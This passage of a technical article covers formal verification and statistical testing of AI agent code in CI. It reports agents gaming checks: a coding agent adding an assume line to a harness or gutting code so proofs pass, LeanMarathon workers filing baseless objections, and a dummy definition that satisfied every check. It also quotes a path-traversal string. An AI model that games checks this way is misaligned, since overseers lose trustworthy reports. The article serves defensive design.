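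*Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes four years of this work at AWS. The team reduces the danger of bad assumptions by writing each function's preconditions into both the library's code and the harness. Every ordinary test then checks whether real callers satisfy them. These checks exposed inconsistent tests in a second library that used the first.

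They first took existing unit tests and replaced the concrete numbers with "any value". This worked badly because the fields of a data structure depend on each other. For example, a list's length must not exceed its capacity. They found it easier to start with a completely unconstrained structure and add assumptions until it was valid. For each type of data, they wrote a reusable function that defines what "valid" means. Writing these functions sometimes settled arguments among the developers, such as whether an empty list may have a leftover pointer. The average harness was about 20 lines long.

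With this method, one engineer and two interns verified 171 functions in AWS's basic C library in 24 weeks. They found 83 problems, all of which were fixed. Only two were high-severity, while 50 were low-severity, mostly missing checks for null pointers (pointers that refer to nothing). The proofs covered 98% of the calls that AWS's encryption toolkit makes to the library. The other 2% involve concurrent code, which the tools could not handle.

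CI runs all the proofs in parallel and shows a tick or a cross for each one beside the ordinary test results. A developer who clicks a cross sees the sequence of steps that leads to the violation. The median proof took 88 seconds, but starting the CI machines took about six minutes on average, so faster proofs would hardly have shortened the wait. Tuttle reports in *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* that more than 20 developers in three AWS teams wrote over 800 such proofs in more than 18 projects, and that CI checked up to 6,000 proofs a day.

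Kani brings the same engine to Rust, a language whose compiler already rules out many memory errors. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop that runs too many times to copy. It comes from Firecracker, the program that runs virtual machines for AWS Lambda, and may need 93 passes to calculate the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. With the bound set to 94, the check did not finish within an hour.

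They then added a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Kani only has to show that one arbitrary pass preserves the condition, so the number of passes no longer matters. This check took 0.54 seconds, but the solver couldn't prove that the result divides both inputs. The contract Kani verified requires only that the result is positive, so a function that always returns 1 would also satisfy it.

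Delmas and colleagues list eleven bugs that other methods had missed and Kani found. In Amazon's implementation of QUIC, a newer internet protocol, random testing ran a function more than 16 million times without a failure, but Kani found a failing case in 20 seconds. The fault occurred near the point where a length needs two bytes instead of one, which random inputs seldom hit. In a time-handling library, one existing test checked for the wrong answer because its author had taken the expected value from the faulty code.

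The projects that run Kani on every change wait between less than a minute and 69 minutes for it to finish. The longest run is for the Rust standard library, which has 16,748 automatically generated harnesses. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) reports that 11,970 of these harnesses passed, but only 989 functions, including some with handwritten harnesses, have been checked against full contracts. The generator also skips more than 9,600 generic functions (those that work on many types of data). The effort found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it did find an incorrect arithmetic result and several documentation errors.

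### One summary per function

SAW needs a specification and CBMC needs a harness. Infer, Facebook's static analyser, examines code without running it and works out for itself what each function requires. Consider two functions in C:

```c
void mark_refunded(struct order *o) {
    o->refunded = 1;
}

void refund(struct order *o, struct log *l) {
    l->count = l->count + 1;
    mark_refunded(o);
}
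```

The analysis begins with `mark_refunded` and assumes nothing about its argument. Writing to the order is safe only if `o` points to allocated memory, so the analysis adds this as a precondition. It stores the result as a procedure summary, which records what a function needs and what it does:

needs: o ↦ –
afterwards: o ↦ (refunded = 1)

Here o ↦ – means that o points to an allocated piece of memory with any contents. The notation comes from separation logic, a logic for reasoning about memory. Its other main symbol is ∗, where A ∗ B means that the memory splits into two separate parts, one described by A and the other by B.

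Next comes `refund`. Its first line needs l ↦ –, so the analysis adds that to the precondition. At the second line, it looks up the summary of `mark_refunded` and has to solve

l ↦ – ∗ M ⊢ o ↦ – ∗ F.

The symbol ⊢ means that whenever the left side is true, the right side is too. M is whatever is missing before the call can be safe, and F is the memory that the call leaves alone. The solution is M = (o ↦ –) and F = (l ↦ –). Logicians call inferring a missing assumption abduction, and because this question asks for two unknowns at once, it is known as bi-abduction. The summary of `refund` follows:

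needs: l ↦ – ∗ o ↦ –
afterwards: l ↦ (count one higher) ∗ o ↦ (refunded = 1)

Suppose a third function calls `refund(find_order(id), l)`, using `find_order`, whose summary shows that it may return a null pointer. A null pointer does not point to allocated memory, and no choice of M can change that, so the analysis reports a possible crash without rereading `refund` or `mark_refunded`. Infer found a real bug of this kind in OpenSSL. The null value originated several calls below the line that used it, and the full explanation took 61 steps.

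Summaries also let the analysis cover only what has changed. If a programmer edits `mark_refunded`, the analysis recomputes that function's summary and can reuse the stored summaries for everything it calls. Callers such as `refund` need to be analysed again only if the new summary differs from the old one. At Facebook, Infer took about 15 to 20 minutes on a typical change, including the time to fetch and build the code, while a run over an entire app could take more than an hour. Infer compared the reports from before and after the change and showed programmers only the new ones.

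Infer version 1.3.0, released in 2026, removed the original bi-abduction checker in favour of a newer one called Pulse, but kept the design based on summaries. *Current State of the Industrial-Strength Infer Static Analysis Platform*, a keynote at the VMCAI conference in January 2026, describes Infer as modular, compositional and built on separation logic. According to Infer's website, Meta runs the tool in CI on every code change for its main apps, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

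### When programmers see the reports

Facebook first ran Infer overnight on its whole Android codebase. The Infer engineers looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none, even though the engineers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. The engineers then had Infer post its findings as comments on each proposed change during code review. Programmers fixed over 70% of the issues reported this way, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate had not changed.

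Facebook's programmers said bug reports were easier to act on during code review, when they already had the code in mind, than from an overnight list, which forced them to stop working on something else. They also said that a comment on a new change usually reached the person who had caused the problem, while an old bug might belong to someone who had left the company.

The jump from almost zero to 70% may not be due to timing alone, because this wasn't a controlled experiment and the bugs themselves probably differed. Old bugs have already survived testing and use, so they tend to matter less. A survey in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) found signs of this. Google's programmers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, against 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase.

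Google had a similar experience. Its first attempt, in 2006, was a dashboard of bugs found overnight, but few programmers visited it. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of the warnings and fixed 640. Many of the others were real bugs that nobody thought worth fixing.

Sadowski and colleagues drew on this experience to define an effective false positive as any report that a programmer sees and doesn't act on. A correct report counts as one if the programmer misunderstands it, but a mistaken report doesn't if it leads the programmer to improve the code anyway. One check correctly flagged calls that used an unsupported formatting code, yet about once a week somebody complained that it was wrong. The complaints stopped after the engineers rewrote the message to say which code the function accepts.

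Google allowed checks that comment during code review to produce up to 10% effective false positives, and switched off any check that exceeded this until its developers improved it. Checks that stop the code from compiling had to produce none. Sadowski had picked the 10% figure somewhat arbitrarily, though it later matched what other companies used. Programmers will look for a way round any check that blocks correct changes every week.

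Kani's developers give a common piece of advice about slow proofs, which is to run proofs on every proposed change but move the slowest ones to a nightly job. This saves time, but these findings suggest that a nightly failure can end up on a list nobody reads. A team can avoid this by sending each failure to the developers who changed the code that day.

### What a pass means

| | SAW on s2n's HMAC | CBMC on AWS's C library | Infer at Facebook |
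|---|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | The code gives the same results as the specification | The code has no memory errors or overflows of the kinds checked | The analysis sees no new bug of the kinds it looks for |
| Limits | Selected key and message lengths, and correct hash functions | Inputs that satisfy the harness's assumptions, and enough loop copies | It can miss bugs, even of those kinds |
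| Running time | About 10 minutes | A median of 88 seconds per proof, plus about 6 minutes to start | 15 to 20 minutes per change, in a codebase of tens of millions of lines |
| Human effort | About three months for HMAC | At most two working days or so per function | No work per function, but specialists who tune the analysis |

Each method can run quickly enough to fit into an ordinary review, but the running times cover very different amounts of code, so they can't be used to compare the tools' speed. The methods differ more in human effort, which grows quickly with the strength of the claim. AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on its newest servers, has about 260,000 lines of formal models and proofs in Isabelle, another proof tool. AWS also runs Kani on this software as a lighter check.

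A team can mix the methods. Infer's kind of analysis suits a large codebase in which one missed crash is tolerable. A harness suits a function that handles untrusted input. An equivalence proof suits a small function with a clear specification where a mistake would do serious harm, which often describes an agent's permission check.

### The ordinary code in an agent system

A harness for the code that handles an agent's tool calls can let the model's output take any value, just as `may_refund_harness` does with the amount. Firecracker's engineers did the same with the memory that a customer's virtual machine shares with the host, because a hostile virtual machine could write anything there. Kani found that a virtual machine could crash Firecracker while starting up.

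A proof of this kind relies on no assumptions about the model, so it remains valid when the provider replaces the model without notice or someone edits the prompt.

**Permission checks.** Take the counter that the previous section suggested for R1, the rule that every large refund needs its own unused approval. For each order, the code stores the number of unused approvals, u. It should preserve

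approvals received = large refunds permitted + u, with u ≥ 0.

A harness starts from any numbers that satisfy this equation, applies one event (either an approval or a request for a large refund) and asserts that the equation still holds. A new order starts with all zeros, which also satisfy it. By induction, the equation holds after any number of events, so the code never permits more large refunds than managers have approved. The check needs no loop and no limit on conversation length.

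The check assumes that the code handles one event at a time. If two requests arrive together, both may read u = 1 before either subtracts one, and the shop pays twice on a single approval. Kani does not cover concurrent code, so the shop should read and reduce the counter in a single database transaction and list that as an assumption. Some teams write their permission rules in a policy language instead, which the section on enforcement explains how to analyse. The program that evaluates the policies also needs checking. When Delmas and colleagues tried Kani on the engine for Cedar, AWS's policy language, they found that certain searches for text with multibyte characters, such as accented letters, could make it crash. Earlier tests had missed this, including tests that compared the engine with a formal model.

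A tool wrapper turns the model's tool call into a request to a real service and turns the response into something the model can read. A harness can replace the service with a stand-in that can return any possible response, including an error or a timeout. The programmer can then prove that the wrapper never reports a failed lookup of earlier refunds as "no earlier refunds", the bug that Song's contracts address. Firecracker's engineers used a stand-in for the system clock that could return any time no earlier than the last one it gave. They found a rounding error that let a virtual machine exceed its data allowance by up to 0.01%. The error depended on timing that ordinary tests could not control precisely enough.

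Wrappers must also treat the model's arguments as untrusted. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, traces data from outside users to sensitive operations. In one example, a web form inserted a member's ID into an address without checking it. An attacker could supply `../../users/delete_user/` as the ID and turn a request to add someone to a group into a request to delete an account. An agent's wrapper that builds an address from an order number has the same weakness if an attacker can influence that number through an email the agent reads.

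**Orchestration code** calls the model, passes its tool calls to the permission check, runs them and decides when to stop. Useful properties to verify include "no tool runs before the permission check has approved the call" and "the agent makes at most 30 tool calls". Much of this code is in Python, which SAW, CBMC and Kani do not support. A team can move the decisions into a small Rust component and verify that component, then cover the rest with tests and static analysis.

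Infer 1.3.0 added support for Python, mainly to find calls that lack the keyword `await`. This mistake can disable a permission check. Suppose `has_approval` is an asynchronous function, which lets other work continue while it waits for a database. The line `if has_approval(order):` looks correct, but it lacks `await`, so Python creates an object representing the unfinished call instead of running the function. Python treats that object as true, so the condition holds for every order and the agent can issue refunds without approval.

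These proofs cover only actions that pass through the verified code. If the agent also has a general command-line tool and can find the payment service's password, it can bypass the permission check. The proofs still hold if the model changes, but they may not hold if a tool changes. For example, a wrapper's proof may rely on a stand-in for the GitHub server that makes new repositories private by default. The proof will still pass if the real server runs an older version that makes them public. The team therefore needs to test the stand-in against the real service and repeat the test whenever either changes.

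## What happens when a change breaks a proof?

When a change breaks a proof that CI reruns, the CI server shows the same failure for four different causes. The code may have a bug, the code may be right and the proof out of date, the team may have decided that the code should now do something else, or the solver may have run out of time. A team that assumes every failure means an outdated proof will eventually adjust the check until a broken program passes it.

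### Four causes of a failed check

The proof for the shop's approval counter relies on the condition a = r + u with u ≥ 0, where a is the number of approvals for an order, r the number of permitted large refunds, and u the number of unused approvals. The shop only wants r ≤ a, so that is the specification. The stronger condition is a proof hint, and a programmer can replace it with any other condition that lets the proof go through.

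Suppose a programmer adds code to help the agent recover from failed payments by returning an approval to the counter whenever the payment service reports an error. The model checker finds that if an error occurs when a = 1, r = 1 and u = 0, the new code sets u = 1, which breaks the condition. One more request then makes r = 2. This is a real bug because the service sometimes pays before it loses the connection, and the customer would then receive two large refunds on one approval. The pipeline should block the change and show these values to the programmer, who can use them in an ordinary test once the code is right.

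Now suppose the programmer replaces the number u with a list of approvals and their amounts, so that an approval for $250 can't cover a refund of $2,500. The new code is correct, but the harness fails because it still refers to u. The proof needs a new hint, namely that a equals r plus the length of the list. The pipeline should hold the change back until the new proof passes, but people don't need to review the hint carefully, because the checker tests it too. The broken HMAC proof in s2n seems to be an example of this.

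A deliberate change to the specification can look exactly like a bug. If the shop raises its limit for refunds without approval from $200 to $300, the old harness reports that the code permits a $250 refund without approval. It would report the same thing if a programmer had mistyped the limit. No tool can tell which happened, because that depends on what the shop decided. The pipeline should therefore require the owner of the refund policy to approve the new limit as a separate proposal, and then rerun every proof that uses the limit.

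A timeout doesn't show whether the code is correct. Even a harmless reordering of two lines can make a solver take much longer. The pipeline should report "undecided" and still block the change, since the last successful proof covered only the old code. Engineers usually fix this by splitting the proof or adding a hint, as Firecracker's engineers did with their loop invariant.

Time limits also cause problems, because the same proof may pass on an idle server and fail on a busy one. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents that write long proofs in Lean. They had at first switched off Lean's internal limit, so a runaway search continued until an outer timeout stopped the whole build, leaving no reproducible sign of what had gone wrong. They then set a fixed limit on computing steps for each theorem, which made runaway searches fail early and at the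 theorem responsible.

A model checker usually returns the values that cause a violation, which helps a team tell a bug from an outdated proof. A proof assistant such as Lean often shows only the step that no longer works, and the theorem may still be true. LeanMarathon's agents therefore try to refute a statement with small numbers and boundary cases before trying to prove it. A counterexample shows that the statement is false, but failing to find one only suggests that a new proof is worth attempting.

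### What proofs have cost to write and maintain

The seL4 kernel is the classic example of how much work a first proof takes. Proving about 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years. Building the kernel had taken about two, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). Kleppmann estimates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. Kleppmann also guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs, and argues that for most systems the bugs would cost less than the proofs.

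At seL4's rate, rewriting 100 lines of code would take 50 person-days of proof work. Maintenance should take much less, since most changes leave most of a proof intact. In 2023, about 16 of 616 pull requests (proposed changes) to AWS's cryptographic library, AWS-LC, needed fixes to the proofs, or 2.6%. AWS calls this a reasonable effort, but doesn't report how long the fixes took or how many of the 16 failures exposed a bug. The 616 may also include many changes unrelated to the verified algorithms, as the s2n runs did.

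In CI, the SAW proofs take 17 minutes for x86 code and two for Arm code, and a separate tool for Arm assembly takes nine. The Coq part takes 28 minutes, mostly to build a library of verified arithmetic. These times add up to 56 minutes, but the whole run takes half an hour, so at least some of the jobs must run in parallel.

The maintenance work also helped AWS make the library faster. Its engineers keep rewriting the arithmetic in hand-tuned assembly, where a subtle mistake could go unnoticed. Each new optimization needs some proof work, but once the proof passes, they can release the code with confidence. Switching to verified routines for large-number arithmetic made RSA signatures 30% to 80% faster on Amazon's own processors and nearly doubled the speed of one elliptic-curve operation.

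Specialists did this proof work. In 2024 the AWS presentation listed "LLM?" beside its maintenance figures, as an open question.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Two years later, language models could write such proofs from scratch. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. To avoid writing specifications, the project reused fuzz tests, which feed a library random bytes and watch for crashes. Many open-source projects already maintain such tests for Google's OSS-Fuzz service. Lim and colleagues describe how the pipeline turns one into a theorem:

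1. It compiles the library and the fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code, the compiler adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. It combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem mechanically. The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB the program ends normally, whatever the modelled operating system returns and however it lays out the memory.
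3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, the current name of Coq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline generates a new theorem from the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

Some fuzz tests also check results, for instance that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem then covers this property too.

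Claude completed proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction, and the property proved is much weaker than seL4's full specification.

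The work uncovered hundreds of bugs. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to generate.

The proofs cover only single-threaded programs with all their libraries compiled in, and they assume that the hardware matches the model. Raising the 64 MB bound requires regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof. A proof about a RISC-V program also doesn't cover the x86 version that many servers run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete 64-bit x86 program running under Linux. The two companies behind the proof believe it is the first of its kind to be published.

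### Redone at each change, or produced once?

The fourth step of the pipeline shows that Claude can prove a program again after a change, at least when the change is its own bug fix. To find out whether continuous verification is practical, a team would want to follow a library through a year of its developers' commits, as AWS did, and record how often the proofs broke and how much each repair cost. Lim and colleagues write that verification still needs several improvements before it can become as routine as fuzzing. These include cheaper proof generation, measured in tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), and the reuse of proofs for shared dependencies. The project is therefore good evidence that AI can produce proofs in bulk, but much weaker evidence that a team could afford new ones for every commit.

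Verifying compiled code probably makes proofs harder to maintain. A one-line edit or a compiler upgrade can move thousands of instructions to new addresses, even if the program's behaviour hardly changes. A proof that uses those addresses may then need repairs in many places.

If proofs are cheap enough to produce, a team can discard a broken one instead of repairing it. LeanMarathon follows this policy within its Lean files. When an agent corrects a statement, Lean recompiles the proofs that depend on it. A proof that still compiles stays unchanged. One that fails is replaced with a placeholder, and another agent later proves the theorem again. No agent may patch part of a finished proof. In the largest of three runs, 12 finished proofs reverted to placeholders. The whole run, not just the work on those 12 proofs, used 71 hours of agent time and about $624 in model calls.

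Rechecking an existing proof takes much less work than writing a new one. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy parts of CPython, the standard program for running Python code, into Lean function by function. Lean checks all 18,898 theorems and lemmas on every build.

But these theorems are about the Lean copy, so if CPython's developers change the original C code, every proof will still pass, even where the copy no longer matches it. Andrews and Zhang test each copied function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. Someone has to repeat those tests with each new version of Python to catch later changes. Anthropic's pipeline avoids this problem because it generates each theorem from the compiled program.

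A proof can still pass after a harmful change if the fuzz test never runs the affected code. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library for reading data in pieces. Its read function limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount remaining. If a program asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test reads only once, so the theorem is true and the proof passes.

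Lim and colleagues propose test programs that try every legal order of calls, and they have released such programs for 29 libraries. These programs are harder to prove because a proof has to cover call sequences of any length, so the researchers offer them as open challenges for AI provers.

### Accepting proofs from an untrusted author

Nobody will read 600,000 lines of proof, and Lim and colleagues see essentially no need for anyone to. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. If somebody claims that 8,051 is not prime and offers 83 × 97 as evidence, anyone can do the multiplication. It doesn't matter whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a faulty program.

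A formal proof is a list of steps, and a proof checker compares each one with a fixed set of logical rules. As Kleppmann argues, it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again.

This argument depends on the few things that the checker can't check. In Anthropic's project, these are the fuzz test, the theorem statement, the models of the processor and operating system, the checker itself, and the machine it runs on. Faults do turn up in such places. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* (April 2026) describes a bug in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. A file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct relied on this runtime, but the proof covered only the library's own code.

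The protection disappears if the author of the proof can also edit the specification. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to get the failing refund harness to pass. The agent could fix the arithmetic overflow in `may_refund`. It could also add one line to the harness:

```c
__CPROVER_assume(amount <= 20000);
```

The harness now covers only refunds of up to $200 and then asserts that no permitted refund exceeds $200. It passes for any version of the code, including one that approves every refund. The checker's result is correct, because the statement it was given is true. An agent rewarded for passing checks has a reason to make such an edit, as Tolmach and Klaus warned. It may also do so without intending to cheat, if it mistakes the failing check for an overly strict test.

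Keeping the harness fixed is not enough when the agent can edit the program, because the agent could make `may_refund` refuse every request and still pass the original harness. In Anthropic's project, Claude could similarly rewrite a library so that it does nothing and therefore never crashes. The pipeline discourages this by penalising patches and giving Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logs every patch for an audit. The shop could add ordinary tests to confirm that the agent can still issue legitimate refunds.

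The specification itself can be protected mechanically. Axiom, a company that uses AI agents to verify cryptographic circuits, runs a Lean tool called a comparator, which checks that an agent has proved the intended theorem and not an altered one. A software team can get much of the same effect from file permissions. The coding agent may edit code and proof hints, but a person must approve any change to a harness, its assumptions or the CI configuration. The CI server should also take these protected files from the main branch, since the agent could have altered the copies in its own proposal. This leaves people with little to read, since the shop's harness, for example, is about a dozen lines long.

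### How LeanMarathon guards its theorems

LeanMarathon translates mathematics papers into Lean, but its rules for merging would suit software as well. Human researchers supply the target theorems. The agents then build a single Lean file, the blueprint, which holds every definition, statement and proof next to an explanation in ordinary mathematical prose. Four kinds of agent work on it, with different permissions:

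- The Blueprinter writes the first version, with a placeholder for each proof.
- The Target-Reviewer compares each target theorem in Lean with the researchers' wording. It can report a mismatch but can't edit anything.
- Each Worker proves one theorem. It can write the proof, any helper lemmas and the accompanying prose. The editing tool rejects an attempt to change the theorem's statement.
- The Refiner corrects faulty statements that the others report, and consults the original paper to do so.

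Every merge has to pass seven automatic checks. One requires the file to compile, with marked placeholders as the only gaps. Four cover bookkeeping, such as whether names are unique. Another compares the results each proof uses with those cited in its prose. The last rejects any lemma that no later result needs, because an agent that strays off topic tends to leave such lemmas behind. A separate rule blocks any merge that changes files outside the blueprint.

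With these rules, the agents proved all seven target theorems from two recent papers and the lemmas they needed, for a total of 258 results. In the first run, 44 of 58 Workers produced proofs that passed the checks and were merged.

None of the seven checks can verify that a statement means what the paper means. The Target-Reviewer, itself a language model, makes that judgment. Zhang and colleagues describe its review as a step before large-scale proving, but the Refiner can still change statements afterwards. A team that copies this design should repeat the review whenever a target statement changes.

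A frozen statement can also be wrong, so a Worker needs a way to object to it. One theorem put an upper bound on an infinite sum. Lean assigns the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge, so the bound held even for series that grow without limit. An agent reported this, and the Refiner added the missing condition.

In an earlier version of the system, a Worker could also give up on a theorem if it estimated that the proof would exceed a certain number of lines. Workers exploited this rule by filing complaints about length that identified no actual defect. After about twelve days and 137 reports, that version still had 26 placeholders and had proved none of its four targets. The current version accepts an objection only if it identifies a concrete fault, such as a counterexample, and it finished the same paper in about three days with 16 reports. However, the current version also let the Refiner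 read the original paper for the first time, so the stricter rule may explain only part of the improvement.

The shop could use the same rule. To challenge a harness, a coding agent would have to describe a specific refund that the harness handles incorrectly, and the owner of the refund policy would decide whether the agent is right.

LeanMarathon failed on one further paper, OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The disproof uses advanced number theory that Lean's library mostly lacks, and the merge rules forbid agents from assuming missing results. The agents invented a dummy record, called it a number field (a central object in that theory) and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The file compiled and passed all seven checks, although it proved nothing about actual number fields. The run then stalled because later steps needed properties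 that the dummy didn't have.

Protecting a theorem therefore means protecting the definitions it uses as well as its wording. If an agent redefines a "large" refund as one above $1 million, the shop's rule r ≤ a stays the same and the proof still passes, but the agent can now pay a $5,000 refund without asking anyone.

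## How can a pipeline test behaviour that cannot be proved?

A proof can show that the shop's code never permits a large refund without an approval, but not that the agent picks the right order when a customer has two, or that it describes the returns policy correctly (R3), because both of these depend on the language model. The shop has to check them by running the agent on test conversations and grading the results. The same conversation can go well on one run and badly on the next, so the pipeline needs statistics to decide whether a change has made the agent worse.

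### What one passing run is worth

Suppose the agent handles a test conversation correctly 95% of the time, and a new prompt lowers this to 85%. A pipeline that runs the conversation once will pass the bad prompt 85% of the time and block a harmless change 5% of the time. Many teams rerun a failed test in case the failure was a fluke, and with one retry the bad prompt passes almost 98% of the time.

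Total scores over many test cases are still noisy. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one model with one prompt on the same 150 maths problems ten times, and accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 pairs of runs, ten differed by at least three percentage points, which a team could easily mistake for a regression. A paired test flagged none of them. This kind of test compares two runs problem by problem and flags a regression only if clearly more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The experiment covers one model at one randomness setting, so the variation may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

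### A gate with three verdicts

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a testing framework for agents in which a check can pass, fail or be inconclusive. A team using it sets a required success rate, such as 85%, runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate. The check passes if the whole interval is at or above 85% and fails if the whole interval is below 85%. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Bhardwaj also led the *Bounded Loops* study of vacuous checks.

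If an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 test runs, or 90%, the interval stretches from about 79% to 96%. At the same success rate over 100 runs, it is 83% to 94%. Both results are inconclusive because the intervals include 85%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower end rises just above 85%.

The gate deploys a change that passes and blocks one that fails. It refers a change to a person if the result is inconclusive or the tests cover too little, for instance because they never use some of the agent's tools. Manual review is reasonable for questions of quality. For safety rules, a gate should count an inconclusive result as a failure, as Song's contracts do. Otherwise a team could get a risky change sent to a reviewer instead of blocked, and perhaps approved, by running too few tests.

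Finding no significant drop isn't enough for a pass either. If the old version succeeds in 19 of 20 runs and the new one in 17 of 20, the difference is not statistically significant, but 20 runs could hardly have detected a real one. Bhardwaj's gate therefore passes a comparison only if the test had enough runs to detect a drop of the size the team cares about. For each version, that number is about

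n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ the new one. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. Small drops from 95% quickly become expensive to detect:

| New success rate | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|
| 85% | 150 |
| 92% | about 1,150 |
| 94% | about 8,900 |

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

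If a new version fails its first five runs, the team learns little from finishing the other 145. But if the team checks the results after every run and stops when they seem convincing, each extra check raises the chance of a wrong conclusion. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, sets stopping rules that keep the rates of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a version close to chosen values.

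Suppose the team compares the new version with two fixed success rates, 95% (good) and 85% (bad). It accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a good version and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. The test keeps a score that starts at zero. After each run, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be at 85% than at 95%:

success: ln(0.85 / 0.95) ≈ −0.111
failure: ln(0.15 / 0.05) ≈ 1.099

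The version passes when the score falls to ln(0.10 / 0.95) ≈ −2.25 and fails when it rises to ln(0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 2.89. These limits come from the error rates. A bad version should fail 90% of the time and a good one only 5% of the time, so a version fails once its results are 18 times as likely for a bad version as for a good one.

Twenty straight successes bring the score to −2.22, which is not enough to pass. The 21st brings it to −2.34, and the version passes. Each failure cancels about ten successes, so a version with one failed run needs 31 successes to pass, and a version with two needs 40. Three failures within the first six runs push the score above 2.89, and the version fails.

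On average, the test takes about 39 runs if the true success rate is 95% and about 34 if it is 85%. A test with a fixed number of runs needs 77 for the same error rates. The sequential test takes longest when the true rate is around 90%, so a team needs to cap the number of runs. A version that reaches the cap without crossing either limit gets the verdict "inconclusive".

Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 runs per scenario in ordinary CI for detecting drops of 15 points or more. That cap would be too low for the 10-point drop in this example. A version that failed even once in its first 21 runs could not pass by run 30, and about two in three good versions would fail at least once in those runs.

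False alarms also add up across a test suite. If the agent succeeds exactly 95% of the time on each of 50 test conversations, a gate that blocks a change when any test fails will block about 92% of harmless changes. Bhardwaj applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the results from most to least suspicious. The most suspicious result counts as a failure only if a result that bad would occur by chance at most 0.1% of the time (5% divided by 50). The threshold for the next is 5% divided by 49, and so on. This controls false alarms, but each test then needs more runs to detect a real drop.

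### Violations too rare to find

A success rate of 95% is not good enough for a rule such as "never send one customer's refund to another". Suppose the agent completes n independent test runs without a violation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

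After 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be 3%. After the 21 straight successes that satisfy Wald's test, it could be as high as 13%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 clean runs, which would cost $4,500 at 15 cents a run and $150,000 at $5 a run. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n for n runs, so the shop would need about 47,000 runs in total.

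Repeating the same 50 conversations 600 times each also gives 30,000 runs, but they show little about how the agent would handle a new conversation. According to Bhardwaj, runs can also fail to be independent samples of the same agent if the provider reuses stored answers to identical requests or updates the model during the test.

The bound also assumes that real customers behave like those in the test. An attacker who finds a wording that makes the agent break a rule will use it every time, even if ordinary customers would rarely use it. A team can write conversations that try to provoke a violation, such as one in which the customer insists that a manager has already approved the refund. These conversations find weaknesses in fewer runs, but the resulting violation rate applies only to conversations of that kind. The shop does better to put strict rules about tool calls in the permission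 check, where formal proof can cover every case.

### Making the tests cheaper

Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each, at $5 to $15 for a complex agent run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. The experiments in *AgentAssay* cost $227 for 7,605 trials, or about three cents a trial. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code). In the 5,250 trials that characterised the models, average output ranged from 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, so these tasks were much shorter than the ones in the cost estimate.

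Sequential testing cut the number of trials per check from 100 to 22, a 78% reduction. But all these runs passed, so each test reached its passing limit about as early as it could. The reduction will be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails. In the 95%-against-85% example, it averages about half.

Bhardwaj also tries to learn more from each run. A pass or a fail is a single bit, while the trace also contains the number of steps, how often the agent used each tool, the length of its answer, its errors and recoveries, and its costs. Bhardwaj turns these into a list of 14 numbers, a behavioural fingerprint. Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions:

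T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × dᵀS⁻¹d.

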